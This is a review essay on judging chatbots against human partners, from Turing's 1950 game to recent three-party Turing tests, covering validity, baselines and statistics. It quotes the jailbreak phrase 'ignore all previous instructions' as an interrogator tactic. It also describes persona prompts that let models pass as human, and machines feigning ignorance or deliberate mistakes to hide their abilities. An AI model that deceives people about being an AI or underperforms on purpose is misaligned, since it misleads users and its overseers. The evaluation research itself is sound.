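# Judging chatbots against human conversation partners: validity problems and alternatives

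## How chatbots came to be compared with human conversation partners

Researchers often evaluate a chatbot by comparing it with a person. Somebody chats with both, or reads conversations by both, and then decides which one was human, which sounded more human or which was better company. The practice goes back to a thought experiment from 1950. Researchers usually apply it to open-domain chatbots, which are meant to converse on any topic with no set task. They usually use open conversations, in which participants are asked to chat but are given no topic, purpose or roles.

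Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a typical version of the test with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a service that supplies paid study participants. In each round, one participant, the interrogator, held two text chats on a split screen, one with another participant and one with an AI system, without knowing which was which. The interrogator wrote first in both chats, and neither partner could see the other's conversation. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose the partner they thought was human, stated how confident they were and gave a reason. The median game lasted eight messages. In one game, the interrogator was 87% confident that GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, was the human, and said it "had human vibes".

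### Three questions about one conversation

Jones and Bergen asked an identification question: which partner is human? It has a right answer, and the experimenter knows it.

The humanness question asks which partner *sounds* more human. It has no right answer, since it asks for a judgment of human-likeness, or how closely a system's conversation seems to the judges to resemble a person's. A tester can ask it about two chatbots or even two people. The preference question asks which partner the judge would rather talk to. In *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) described the goal of their research at Facebook as building an agent that people on average prefer to a human partner in open conversation. They stressed that this differs from fooling people about what the agent is, and they thought it was an easier problem.

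The same set-up can be used to ask any of these questions. Jones and Bergen's interrogators could have chosen, after their five minutes, the partner they wanted to keep talking to, and the same chats would have produced a preference score. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) did something similar, testing different wordings on readers of a single pair of conversations, one by a person and one by a weak chatbot. Agreement among readers was 87.5% for "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", 76.9% for "Which speaker sounds more human?" and 71.4% when they had to guess which speaker was the bot. With about 20 readers per wording, those gaps amount to a few people. It is more telling that the paper classed the guess about the bot under "humanness", as another way of asking the same thing. These questions are easy to conflate, and the difference matters because a chatbot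 can do well on one and worse on another.

### Validity, baselines and parity

Whichever question the judges answer, the score is useful only if the test has construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it by the evidence a score provides for claims about what is being measured. Its 29 reviewers examined 445 published tests of language models and found that only 53% of the articles offered evidence of validity in this sense.

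A common threat to validity is a confound, which is a difference between the compared conditions, other than the one under study, that could explain the result. If a chatbot answers instantly while the human partner needs time to type, judges could identify the chatbot by its speed, and the score would then reflect typing speed. Jones and Bergen addressed this by delaying the AI's messages according to their length. Output format is a less obvious confound. Bean and colleagues point out that a fifth of the tests they reviewed require a particular format, so a model may fail because of the format even if it has the ability being tested.

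The human baseline is the group of people, and their conversations, that testers score a system against. A system reaches human parity when its score equals this baseline or, in a head-to-head comparison, when judges choose it 50% of the time.

Under the second version of parity, a chatbot that nobody can tell from a person will get 50%, but so will any chatbot if the judges are guessing or not paying attention. A tester therefore needs some proof that the judges can detect a difference when there is one. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, for this purpose. Interrogators took it for the human in 23% of its games, so they were evidently not guessing.

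### From Turing's game to star ratings

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions, and an interrogator has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. This first form of the game therefore used a strict human baseline, the rate at which a man succeeds in the same deception. The paper's better-known number comes from Turing's forecast that, within about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making a correct identification after five minutes.

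Turing's interrogator could raise any subject, and the sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a long addition and a chess problem. But the interrogator's task was always to identify the impostor.

The Loebner Prize, named after the businessman who founded it, turned the game into an annual contest. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) is a referee's account of the first contest, held in Boston on November 8, 1991. The organisers recruited ten judges from the general public through a newspaper advertisement. Each judge spent about seven minutes at each of eight terminals, six connected to programs and two to people. There should have been four people, but the rented equipment failed. Because no program of the time had a chance of passing as human in unrestricted conversation, each terminal had one announced topic, and the rules forbade "trickery or guile".

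Each judge ranked the terminals from least to most human-like, to measure humanness, and then drew a line across the list to separate computers from people, to measure identification. The two measures gave quite different impressions. In the average ranking, both people finished above all six programs. Yet five of the ten judges put the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side of the line, and judges made that mistake eight times across all the programs. Three judges took Cynthia Clay, who was chatting about Shakespeare, for a computer, and at least one of them reasoned that no human would know so much about him.

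Shieber did not think the programs deserved credit for those errors, and the details support him. Weintraub's announced topic was "whimsical conversation", so judges could mistake a nonsensical reply for whimsy. The form also made errors more likely. Judges knew that at least two of the terminals were human, and after the equipment failure exactly two were. A judge who mistook a person for a computer therefore had to label a computer as human to follow the instructions. Shieber thought this might account for one or two of the mistakes. The contest still ran for decades and, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ended in 2020 with its grand prize unclaimed.

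Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams, removed the human partner. Users who asked the Alexa voice assistant for a chat got one of the competing chatbots at random, without being told its name. Afterwards Alexa asked them to answer the question "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" with a rating from 1 to 5 stars. This is a kind of preference question, but without a second partner for comparison. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues explain why the organisers rejected the Turing test. They argue that a system with so much stored knowledge need not answer as a person would, and that a test of plausibility encourages safe replies with little content. They also wanted judges to attend to the conversation rather than try to expose the machine.

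The ratings come from the people who had the conversations and number in the hundreds of thousands, but they are noisy. The average was about 3 stars, with a standard deviation of 1.5 on a scale only four points wide. The wording of the question also mattered, and the average dropped to 2.4 when Amazon recruited more than 2,000 users to rate how engaging the chatbots were. In five smaller studies, users gave several chatbots the same number of stars even though they had a clear order of preference among them. Without a human baseline, nobody can tell whether 3 stars is close to what a friendly stranger would have received or far below it.

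### Meena and the 86% human score

Evaluations of two 2020 chatbots, Google's Meena and Facebook's Blender, revived the comparison with a human baseline. Newer systems have since superseded both. Jones and Bergen's interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games when it had a persona prompt (an instruction that tells a model what kind of person to present itself as), and in the Finnish test of *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), judges' final verdicts on a language model were correct in 17 of 36 games. The older methods are still worth examining because the claims of near-human conversation based on them depended on choices that any such test has to make.

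Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social media conversation. To score it they devised the Sensibleness and Specificity Average, or SSA. Paid online workers look at each reply and decide whether it makes sense in context. If it does, they decide whether it is specific to that context. When one speaker says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but would fit dozens of other conversations, while a reply about Roger Federer is specific. A reply that makes no sense automatically counts as not specific. The final score is the mean of two percentages:

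SSA = (share of replies that make sense + share of replies that are specific) / 2

Adiwardana and colleagues included the second question because of GenericBot, a trivial program they wrote as a check. It answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". On a fixed set of prompts, workers judged 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a real neural chatbot. A test of sensibleness alone would therefore have ranked GenericBot above DialoGPT, which is a clear failure of construct validity. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT.

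For the main result, workers chatted with each system about anything they liked for 14 to 28 turns. They knew they were talking to an experimental chatbot, so they were not judging whether it was human. The human baseline, from chats between company volunteers, was 86%, the average of the share of turns that made sense (97%) and the share that were specific (75%). The full version of Meena, with a filter for unwanted replies and a rule against repeating itself, scored 79%, and the basic version scored 72%. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, each scored 56%.

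Adiwardana and colleagues asked workers whether replies looked human and found that SSA tracked the answers closely across the systems they compared (R² = 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This is real evidence that SSA reflects human-likeness, and many tests have less. However, it concerns single replies, and the comparison ranges from quite bad chatbots to people, so almost any sensible measure would rank them correctly. SSA also leaves out humour and empathy, as Adiwardana and colleagues acknowledge. A further doubt comes from Cleverbot, which scored 44% on the fixed prompts but 56% in free chat. They suggest this may be because short free chats contain many greetings and goodbyes, which Cleverbot handled well.

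The human figure of 86% is also an odd target. People lose points mostly by being vague, when they are short of ideas or not very interested. A chatbot that was never vague could score higher than people without being any more like a person.

### Blender and the 49% result

Facebook's researchers instead had judges compare whole conversations. Li and colleagues had designed the procedure, called ACUTE-Eval, to avoid two weaknesses of earlier methods. Comparisons of single replies miss faults that build up over a conversation, such as repetition, and numerical ratings are less reliable because some raters are generous and others strict.

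In ACUTE-Eval, the tester first collects conversations from each system. A reader then sees two of them side by side, with one speaker highlighted in each and the other in grey, and chooses between the highlighted speakers. This is a third-party rating, meaning that the reader judges conversations without having taken part in them. To check attention, the tester starts every reader with a pair that compares a person with a weak chatbot, and discards the answers of anyone who doesn't rate the person higher. Li and colleagues chose the wording of each question through the trials described above, keeping the phrasings that produced the most agreement. Such agreement shows that readers understand a question in much the same way, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the question captures the quality of interest.

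*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) applied the procedure to several versions of Blender. Paid workers held 100 open conversations with each version, starting with "Hi!" and lasting at least 14 turns. Readers preferred the best version to Meena in 75% of comparisons. They preferred it in 49% of comparisons with conversations between two people, which came from the Meena study, and preferred Meena to those same conversations in 28%.

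Blender's 49% is effectively human parity on the preference question, not the rate at which it passed for human. Preference and humanness results can rank even two versions of the same chatbot differently. When readers compared Blender with Meena, one version won 75% on preference and 65% on humanness, while a version trained to avoid overused phrases won 64% on preference and 70% on humanness.

The figure is also less precise than it looks. Readers chose a much smaller version of Blender over the human chats in 42% of comparisons, and that result was not significantly different from an even split either. Because the test could not distinguish 42% from 50%, it is weak evidence of a tie.

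The winning version also had to produce at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each reply. Without that minimum, the same model won only 21% of its comparisons with human conversations, 28 points lower than with it. The minimum raised the model's average reply from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, compared with 18 for people chatting with each other. Reply length is therefore a serious candidate for a confound in measuring how well a model converses, although the longer replies may well have been better ones, with more detail.

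*How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) argues for tests built on speech events, which are kinds of conversation that people recognise by their purpose, such as small talk or making plans. It accepts the 49% as near-human performance, but adds the condition "given their evaluation framework". Blender's own developers did not believe they were anywhere near as close to solving open-domain conversation as the evaluation indicated. One reason is that Blender repeats itself across conversations, which a reader who sees one short conversation at a time cannot notice. Their records show that Blender used the phrase "do you have" 110 times in its 100 conversations, compared with six times in the same number of human utterances.

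## The case for the human partner as the standard

A person may still be the right standard for a chatbot, even though the procedure that produced Blender's 49% was flawed. The oldest argument for the comparison is that a judge can test almost anything people do with words when the conversation has no set limits.

### Turing's argument from free questioning

Turing thought that questions and answers could introduce "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". Typing the replies excludes only traits he considered irrelevant, such as looks and physical speed, and keeps whatever people can put into words. A fixed set of tasks covers less, and developers can build a program around it. An interrogator who may change the subject at any moment is much harder to prepare for.

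The interrogator can also ask follow-up questions. Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the witness has written a sonnet that begins by comparing somebody to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan. The witness objects that nobody would want the comparison and, when the examiner brings up Christmas, explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Each question depends on the previous answer, so a program with a stock of prepared replies would soon run out. The argument assumes that interrogators will ask such questions.

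Turing also appealed to consistency. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so people judge others by what they say and do, and follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected that most people who demanded more of a machine would, if pressed, accept the game rather than doubt that other people think.

Turing conceded that the game is weighted against the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would give himself away by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in a different way from a man and fail to imitate him. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", but he answered that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. Success is therefore evidence of ability, even though a machine that fails may only be different. He also expected a machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to hide its strengths. In his sample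 dialogue, the witness takes about 30 seconds over a long addition and gets an answer that is off by 100.

### A goal for conversation without a task

Roller and colleagues turned to the human partner as a standard because success in open-ended chat is hard to measure. A booking system succeeds when it books the right ticket, but a chat has no such end point. Researchers cannot score replies by their overlap with a reference answer, because a question like "What are you doing tonight?" has many good answers that share few words. Counting turns rewards a chatbot that annoys users by repeatedly asking for clarification, and counting return visits rewards one that starts conversations nobody asked for. Ratings on a five-point scale shift as the pool of raters changes, and the first system people rate can influence the scores they give to the next.

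Roller and colleagues aimed for an agent that people prefer on average to a human partner, which they called "superhuman". This goal is attractive because testers can find a person to chat about any topic, and the comparison still works when users know which partner is the chatbot. Roller and colleagues did not think preference covered everything, and also wanted an agent that keeps learning, has interesting things to say and behaves well.

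Roller and colleagues did not know whether people differ in how much empathy they want from a conversation partner. If people do differ, a chatbot could win on average while a large minority found it unbearable, and the result would depend on which people the testers had recruited.

### Standing in for a person

A third argument concerns substitutability, which is whether a system can take a real person's place without the other person in the conversation noticing. Jones and Bergen (2026) describe the test as a measure of this in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the journal version of their 2025 preprint. Employers could use such a system in jobs that consist of short exchanges, and fraudsters could use it to pose as people, whether or not it thinks or is good company.

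Testing whether a chatbot can replace a person requires comparing it with one. The right judges are the people who might notice the replacement, even if an expert would be better at spotting it. But this argument supports only the identification question. Someone can prefer a chatbot's conversation while being quite sure that a chatbot produced it, so substitutability doesn't support scores like Blender's.

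Jones and Bergen also explain why the interrogator should talk to a person and a machine at once. In a two-party test, the interrogator can only compare the one partner with a mental picture of how people talk, and can call every partner human. In a three-party test, the interrogator has a real person for comparison and knows that exactly one partner is a machine. Jones and Bergen expected the three-party test to be harder for the machine, and in earlier tests of this kind interrogators had identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

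### Gonçalves's defence of the test

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) answers six common criticisms of the test and traces most of them to Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA. In this account, Turing asked whether a machine could learn enough to pass for a person, Weizenbaum set out to discover how little a machine needed to seem intelligent, and critics then blamed Turing for Weizenbaum's version.

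One criticism is that the test encourages people to build machines that fool others. Gonçalves replies that Turing ruled out machines built for the purpose. In a 1951 lecture, Turing warned against arranging a machine's education so that it produced a result its makers had planned, and called this "a gross form of cheating". Another criticism is that people are too easily fooled for their verdicts to mean much. Turing acknowledged in 1948 that whether something seems intelligent depends partly on the observer's state of mind and training. According to Gonçalves, he still wanted average interrogators because experts make the opposite mistake and stop calling an ability intelligent once they can explain it.

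Other critics find the 1950 paper unserious or contradictory, partly because the game keeps changing. Gonçalves reads the different versions as replies to particular opponents. Turing had been content to test machines at chess until the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi objected and demanded mastery of language. Gonçalves answers the complaint that the test is a poor benchmark by saying that Turing meant it as a thought experiment about what digital computers could do. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, admired the paper but in 1995 urged Hugh Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize".

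The last two criticisms concern consequences. Gonçalves disagrees that imitation is a harmful goal, arguing that machines displaced workers long before Turing and that the problem is how societies share the gains. Gonçalves also disagrees that passing the test teaches nothing about AI, because it has shown that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules.

Much of this is persuasive as history, but it gives little support for scoring chatbots, so the case for recent tests has to rest on their findings. If Turing's game was a thought experiment, nobody can appeal to his authority to justify a percentage obtained from paid participants. His ban on machines built to pass is also a problem for recent tests, because their best results depend on prompts that tell a model how to act like an ordinary person. Gonçalves accepts that language models now pass but doesn't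 explain why such a prompt is not the coaching that Turing excluded.

### What Jones and Bergen found

Jones and Bergen ran their experiment first with undergraduates, whose average age was 21, and then with Prolific workers, whose average age was 39. In each round, an interrogator talked with two hidden partners, called witnesses, who both tried to convince the interrogator that they were human. Each participant played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness. Participants could send messages of up to 300 characters and did not learn after each round whether they had been right. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

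The language models are old by current standards. GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B date from 2024, and GPT-4.5 from early 2025. Jones and Bergen gave all of them a basic prompt explaining that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. The prompt also included recent news and facts that human participants would know, such as the pay on Prolific or the psychology courses on offer. For some games, Jones and Bergen also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this persona and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models.

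The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator judged the AI system to be the human. It includes a later experiment with 15-minute conversations.

| AI witness | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
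| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

With the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 beat the human witnesses significantly more than half the time in both groups. LLaMa did so only among Prolific workers, and its 45% win rate among students was not significantly different from 50%. Without the persona, both models clearly lost among students but not among Prolific workers. The prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 percentage points. Without it, GPT-4.5 was only 13 points ahead of ELIZA, and the difference was not statistically significant in either group.

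The 73% is therefore a result for GPT-4.5 with a particular set of instructions. Jones and Bergen think the result still holds, since every program, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind, and developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. But they conclude that the models could not easily work out what would make them seem human. In UC San Diego's press release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models could appear human-like but were perhaps less able "to figure out what it would take".

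This may already be out of date. For the Finnish test in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen described their experiment to a language model and asked it to write the role prompt. The prompt contained sensible instructions for the imitator to seem like an ordinary person instead of an intelligent or helpful one, use incomplete sentences and small hesitations, and avoid lists and constant friendly validation. They did not test the model without this prompt, so nobody knows how much it helped.

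Jones and Bergen ran the longer experiment to meet the objection that five minutes is too short to expose an impostor. They recruited 205 Prolific workers for 396 games, none of which could end early. The typical conversation had 22 messages, and interrogators still did no better than chance against the two language models. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, so the fall from GPT-4.5's 73% to GPT-5's 59% could be due to the change of model as much as the extra time. LLaMa, the only language model in both experiments, fell from 65% to 56% among Prolific workers, a drop small enough to be chance. Fifteen minutes was evidently not enough to expose these models, but that is little evidence about a conversation of several hours.

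### What the interrogators asked

Turing's argument depends on interrogators using their freedom to ask about anything, but Jones and Bergen's interrogators mostly made small talk. In 61% of games they asked about things like the witness's day or job, and in 50% about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. (A game could fall into several categories.) In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the category closest to Turing's sums and chess problems.

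Interrogators were right most often when they typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model drop its role. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that questions about experience may fail because models are trained on many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. They also warn that few interrogators tried the odd tactics, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with.

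When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often cited linguistic style (27%), such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23%). Many cited only a feeling. Interrogators were more accurate when they judged a witness by how it handled questions, or by its not knowing something that any AI should know. To be convincing, a machine now has to feign ignorance, much as Turing's machine would have had to make arithmetic mistakes.

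Some of the mistakes about ELIZA also followed a logic. One interrogator judged it human because "I don't think AI would be so rude". Interrogators compared each witness with their own ideas of a person and a machine, and both ideas can be wrong. Jones and Bergen therefore treat the test as a measure of human-likeness more than of intelligence.

All this weakens Turing's argument from generality, at least for five-minute tests with untrained interrogators. The interrogators could have brought up any subject, but most conversations stayed on the topics strangers usually discuss. The argument from substitutability is weakened much less, because small talk between strangers is one of the situations in which a machine might take a person's place unnoticed.

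### From "not told apart" to "equal"

Jones and Bergen write that a machine scoring 50% in a three-party test is "indistinguishable" from a human. This treats the failure to detect a difference as proof that there is none. But judges may also score near 50% because they are careless, because there were too few games, or because some of them are misled by the same clues that help others. The problem is worse under the common rule that a machine passes unless judges do significantly better than chance, which makes a small study easier to pass than a large one. With five games, the machine would pass a standard two-sided test even if the judges were right all five times.

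The games against ELIZA rule out general carelessness, but ELIZA is a very crude program, and a test that detects it may still miss a subtler difference. Among students, for example, LLaMa won 49 of 108 games, which gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data) of about 36% to 55%. The students may have been unable to tell LLaMa from their classmates, but the interval also allows for them being able to pick out the classmate more than 60% of the time.

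A score well above 50% avoids this difficulty. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of 254 games (73%, with a confidence interval of about 67% to 78%), which is too many to explain by guessing. Each interrogator played only one game against this version, so a few gullible people could not have inflated the total.

GPT-4.5's 73% score is evidence of a difference between the model and the human witnesses, because interrogators would have split evenly if the two had been indistinguishable. They noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who learned this could do quite well by choosing the partner who seemed less human. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that, in one sense, the model might have failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also vary in how human they seem, and that a successful machine need only seem more human than most of them. They add that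 the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. This is a fair defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 could replace a stranger in a short chat, but it does not show that the two conversed alike.

There is direct evidence that they did not. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues, including Jones (2026), had software pick the human witness in 557 pairs of conversations from the same experiments. The original interrogators had been right in 54.6% of these games. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, was right in 77.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, in 89.4%. The persona cut Claude's accuracy to 59% but made little difference to GPTZero's.

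GPTZero relies on statistical patterns in word choice, which a person chatting might never notice or care about. Some of the language models that Hager and colleagues tested as judges are also newer than the models they judged, and may have seen similar text in training. Even so, the transcripts contained differences that the interrogators missed. "Indistinguishable" is accurate only if it means indistinguishable to these people in these conditions. In a different set-up, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions in which everyone was both judge and respondent. The models passed for human only some of the time.

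The Finnish test shows how little a small null result can establish. Segersven and Henttonen expected their judges to identify the model, ChatGPT 5.2, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. Each judge questioned a person and the model, compared their answers, and gave a final verdict after at least three rounds. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were incorrect, and 3 counted as undecided because the judges had chosen the lowest confidence level. The model passed under the rule Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance.

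Their measure, the identification ratio, runs from −1 (every verdict wrong) to 1 (every verdict right), with 0 for chance. Its confidence interval follows from the standard deviation of 0.97 that they report:

Identification ratio = (17 − 16) / (17 + 16 + 3) = 0.03

Standard error = 0.97 / √36 = 0.16

95% confidence interval = 0.03 ± 2.03 × 0.16, or about −0.30 to 0.36

If each undecided verdict counts as half right, this corresponds to judges who are correct between 35% and 68% of the time. Leaving out the undecided verdicts gives almost the same range. The result makes it unlikely that ChatGPT 5.2 was as easy to spot as ELIZA, which Jones and Bergen's interrogators identified in 77% of games, but it cannot rule out that the model was as easy to spot as GPT-4.5 without a persona, which they identified in 64%. Even if the Finnish judges' true accuracy were 65%, 36 games would probably have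 been too few to show that they did better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen would have needed about 100 games to narrow the range to ten points either side of 50%, and nearly 400 to narrow it to five.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, handled a similar problem more cautiously. They built a system that imitates one of the authors and asked that author's friends and colleagues to tell it from the real person. In 7 of 10 rounds, judges chose the system over a human friend imitating the same person. That is 70%, close to GPT-4.5's 73%, but with ten rounds the confidence interval runs from about 40% to 89%. Wellyanto and colleagues noted that their study could detect only large effects, and they treated the figure as suggestive.

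The Finnish verdicts also show how an overall result close to chance can come from judges who notice real differences but disagree about which ones are human. In 23 rounds, judges cited colloquial language as a sign that a reply came from a person. They were right in 2 of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6, because the model was usually the one writing colloquially. Judges who looked for memories, feelings and personal tastes were right somewhat more often than wrong. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the judges could detect differences, but that some of their criteria misled them.

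## The case that conversation needs a shared purpose

Jones and Bergen's interrogators could ask about anything, and mostly made small talk. In *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*, Skantze and Doğruöz (2023) argue that testers should expect open conversations to be narrow, which they call the open-domain paradox. People talk in different ways because they talk in different situations. Testers who remove the situation to keep the conversation open also remove most of the reasons people have for doing anything except small talk. Their position paper relies mainly on theories of how people understand each other.

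### What conversation partners assume they share

The main theory concerns common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that conversation partners take each other to share. Two people can believe the same thing without it being common ground. In *Using Language*, Clark (1996) imagines a father and son who both think they have an understanding that the father will be home at six. Each thinks so because he left a note, which the other never read. They agree about the time, but neither has good grounds for thinking that the other knows it.

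Clark, a psychologist, therefore defines common ground by its basis, meaning the evidence that the partners share. A proposition p is common ground for a group if there is some basis b such that:

1. everyone in the group has information that b holds;
2. b indicates to everyone that everyone has this information;
3. b indicates to everyone that p.

An instruction meets these conditions if a tester reads it aloud to both participants, but not if only one of them receives it. The instruction to chat about anything can therefore create common ground, but it establishes little more than that both people are there to chat.

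Clark distinguishes two sources of common ground. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, such as the speakers of a language or the members of a profession. Two people at a party who discover they both love classical music can each assume the other knows a lot about it, which gives them plenty to discuss. Personal common ground comes from experiences people have had together, including what they have already said to each other.

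Strangers have to find out what they share. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they ask questions like "Are you from around here?", rely on introductions by friends, and draw conclusions from accents and clothes. They also find common ground by chance, as when a visitor spots a book of Mozart sonatas on a colleague's piano. Anonymous partners in a text chat have only their questions and what they can infer from each other's writing.

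People need common ground for joint activities, which they do by coordinating with each other. Tennis players must take for granted that they both know the rules and are both committed to the current game. Similarly, people in a conversation need to agree on what they are doing.

Common ground also saves effort. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied how pairs of people agree on a way to refer to something. One person offers a phrase, and the two repair, expand or replace it until both accept it. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs concluded that partners try to minimise their joint effort, now called the principle of least collaborative effort. It explains why colleagues may need only one word when strangers would need several sentences.

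The evidence for this principle is mixed. Davies (2006) coded how much effort speakers put into their utterances and found more support for the idea that they save their own effort than that they save effort as a pair. The paradox holds either way, because participants with no particular purpose can save both kinds of effort by asking the usual questions about work and the weekend.

### How the activity gives a sentence its meaning

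In 1979 the linguist Stephen Levinson introduced the term "activity type" for a kind of event that people in a culture recognise, such as a job interview, a football game or a dinner party. Each has a goal, a beginning and an end, and limits on what participants may contribute (Archer, Jagodziński and Jagodziński, 2021, *Activity Types and Genres*). Levinson thought these limits had a "mirror image" in how people interpret what they hear. Someone who knows what is allowed in an activity can work out what an otherwise ambiguous remark is meant to do.

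If two friends are deciding how to spend a shared prize and one asks "How do we split the money?", a sensible reply might be "Half on a holiday, and we save the rest." If the same question comes up in a divorce, the reply might be "I paid the deposit, so I should get more." In a maths lesson, it might be "In the ratio two to three." None of these answers would make sense in the other two situations.

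*How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?*, an earlier paper by Doğruöz and Skantze, describes a small trial in which a tester told the chatbot Blender that they had 1,000 dollars and should decide together how to spend it. When the tester asked how to split the money, Blender treated the question as one about banking instead of their joint decision. It suggested going to the bank for a cashier's check, then said it wasn't sure how much cashing one would cost.

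This illustrates Levinson's point well, but it is not an example of missing context, because the tester had already mentioned the decision twice. Blender had the information it needed but failed to use it, so a test with more context would have exposed the weakness but not fixed it.

### A taxonomy of speech events

Skantze and Doğruöz describe the variety in human conversation using a list of speech events, a term close in meaning to Levinson's activity types. The communication researchers Daena Goldsmith and Leslie Baxter published the list in 1996. They had asked 48 university students to keep a diary of their conversations for a week, then sorted the 903 entries into types and compared the types by how formal, involving and positive they were.

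Skantze and Doğruöz give the total as 39 speech events, although they list only 29. They arrange these in three groups:

| Group | Events listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Informal or superficial talk | 11 | Small talk, to pass the time and avoid being rude; gossip, about somebody who is absent; reminiscing, about a shared past |
| Involving talk | 8 | Making up, when someone apologises; breaking bad news; talking about problems, when the other person tries to help |
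| Goal-directed talk | 10 | Making plans; asking a favour; persuading someone to do something |

The list shows how much an open conversation can leave out, but it doesn't cover all human talk. It came from a study of students, which is why it includes "class information talk" but no medical consultation or sales call. The students wrote fewer than three entries a day on average, so they presumably left out many brief exchanges. The categories also overlap. Some depend on a purpose and others on the time of day, and a person can complain while recapping the day's events. Doğruöz and Skantze acknowledge in their earlier paper that a different group of people, or a longer study, might have produced a different list.

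The same topic can come up in different speech events. In Skantze and Doğruöz's example, one person may ask another to describe a trip to Paris, ask what to see there, or suggest that they plan a trip together. The word "domain" in "open-domain chatbot" could refer to either topics or speech events. For example, a chatbot could make small talk about many topics but never help anyone reach a decision.

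Few people could pass a test that covered every topic in every speech event. A travel agent will discuss the price of a trip to Egypt and insurance for it, but probably won't help a customer choose a souvenir. People choose whom to talk to depending on the topic. A chatbot that could do everything would therefore handle a wider range of conversation than any one person in the human baseline.

### The paradox as an argument

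Set out in steps, Skantze and Doğruöz's argument is:

1. Human conversation is varied because people talk in many specific contexts.
2. An open conversation removes most of this context.
3. Therefore, an open conversation produces only a narrow range of speech events.

If this argument is right, a good score in an open conversation is weak evidence of how a chatbot would handle other speech events. This conclusion also has some direct support, since Doğruöz and Skantze found that nearly all the Meena test chats they classified were small talk. The argument still matters because it is meant to explain that finding and show that it will recur in other tests.

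The claim that context produces variety has strong support in theory but less in experiments. Skantze and Doğruöz mention a simulation of a virtual town where characters controlled by a language model made small talk, caught up with each other and planned a Valentine's Day party. This fits the claim, but nobody classified the conversations or ran the same characters without the town.

Context also may not account for everything that matters in a conversation. Schegloff (1999), in *Discourse, pragmatics, conversation, analysis*, discusses the disputed claim that ordinary conversation is the fundamental form of talk. All forms of talk require some of the same skills, such as taking turns and repairing misunderstandings, and a test based on small talk can measure these. A chatbot that cannot clear up a misunderstanding about the weather will probably not do better when it is making plans. But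 doing well on such a test doesn't show that a chatbot can make plans, because that also requires keeping track of what the partners have agreed.

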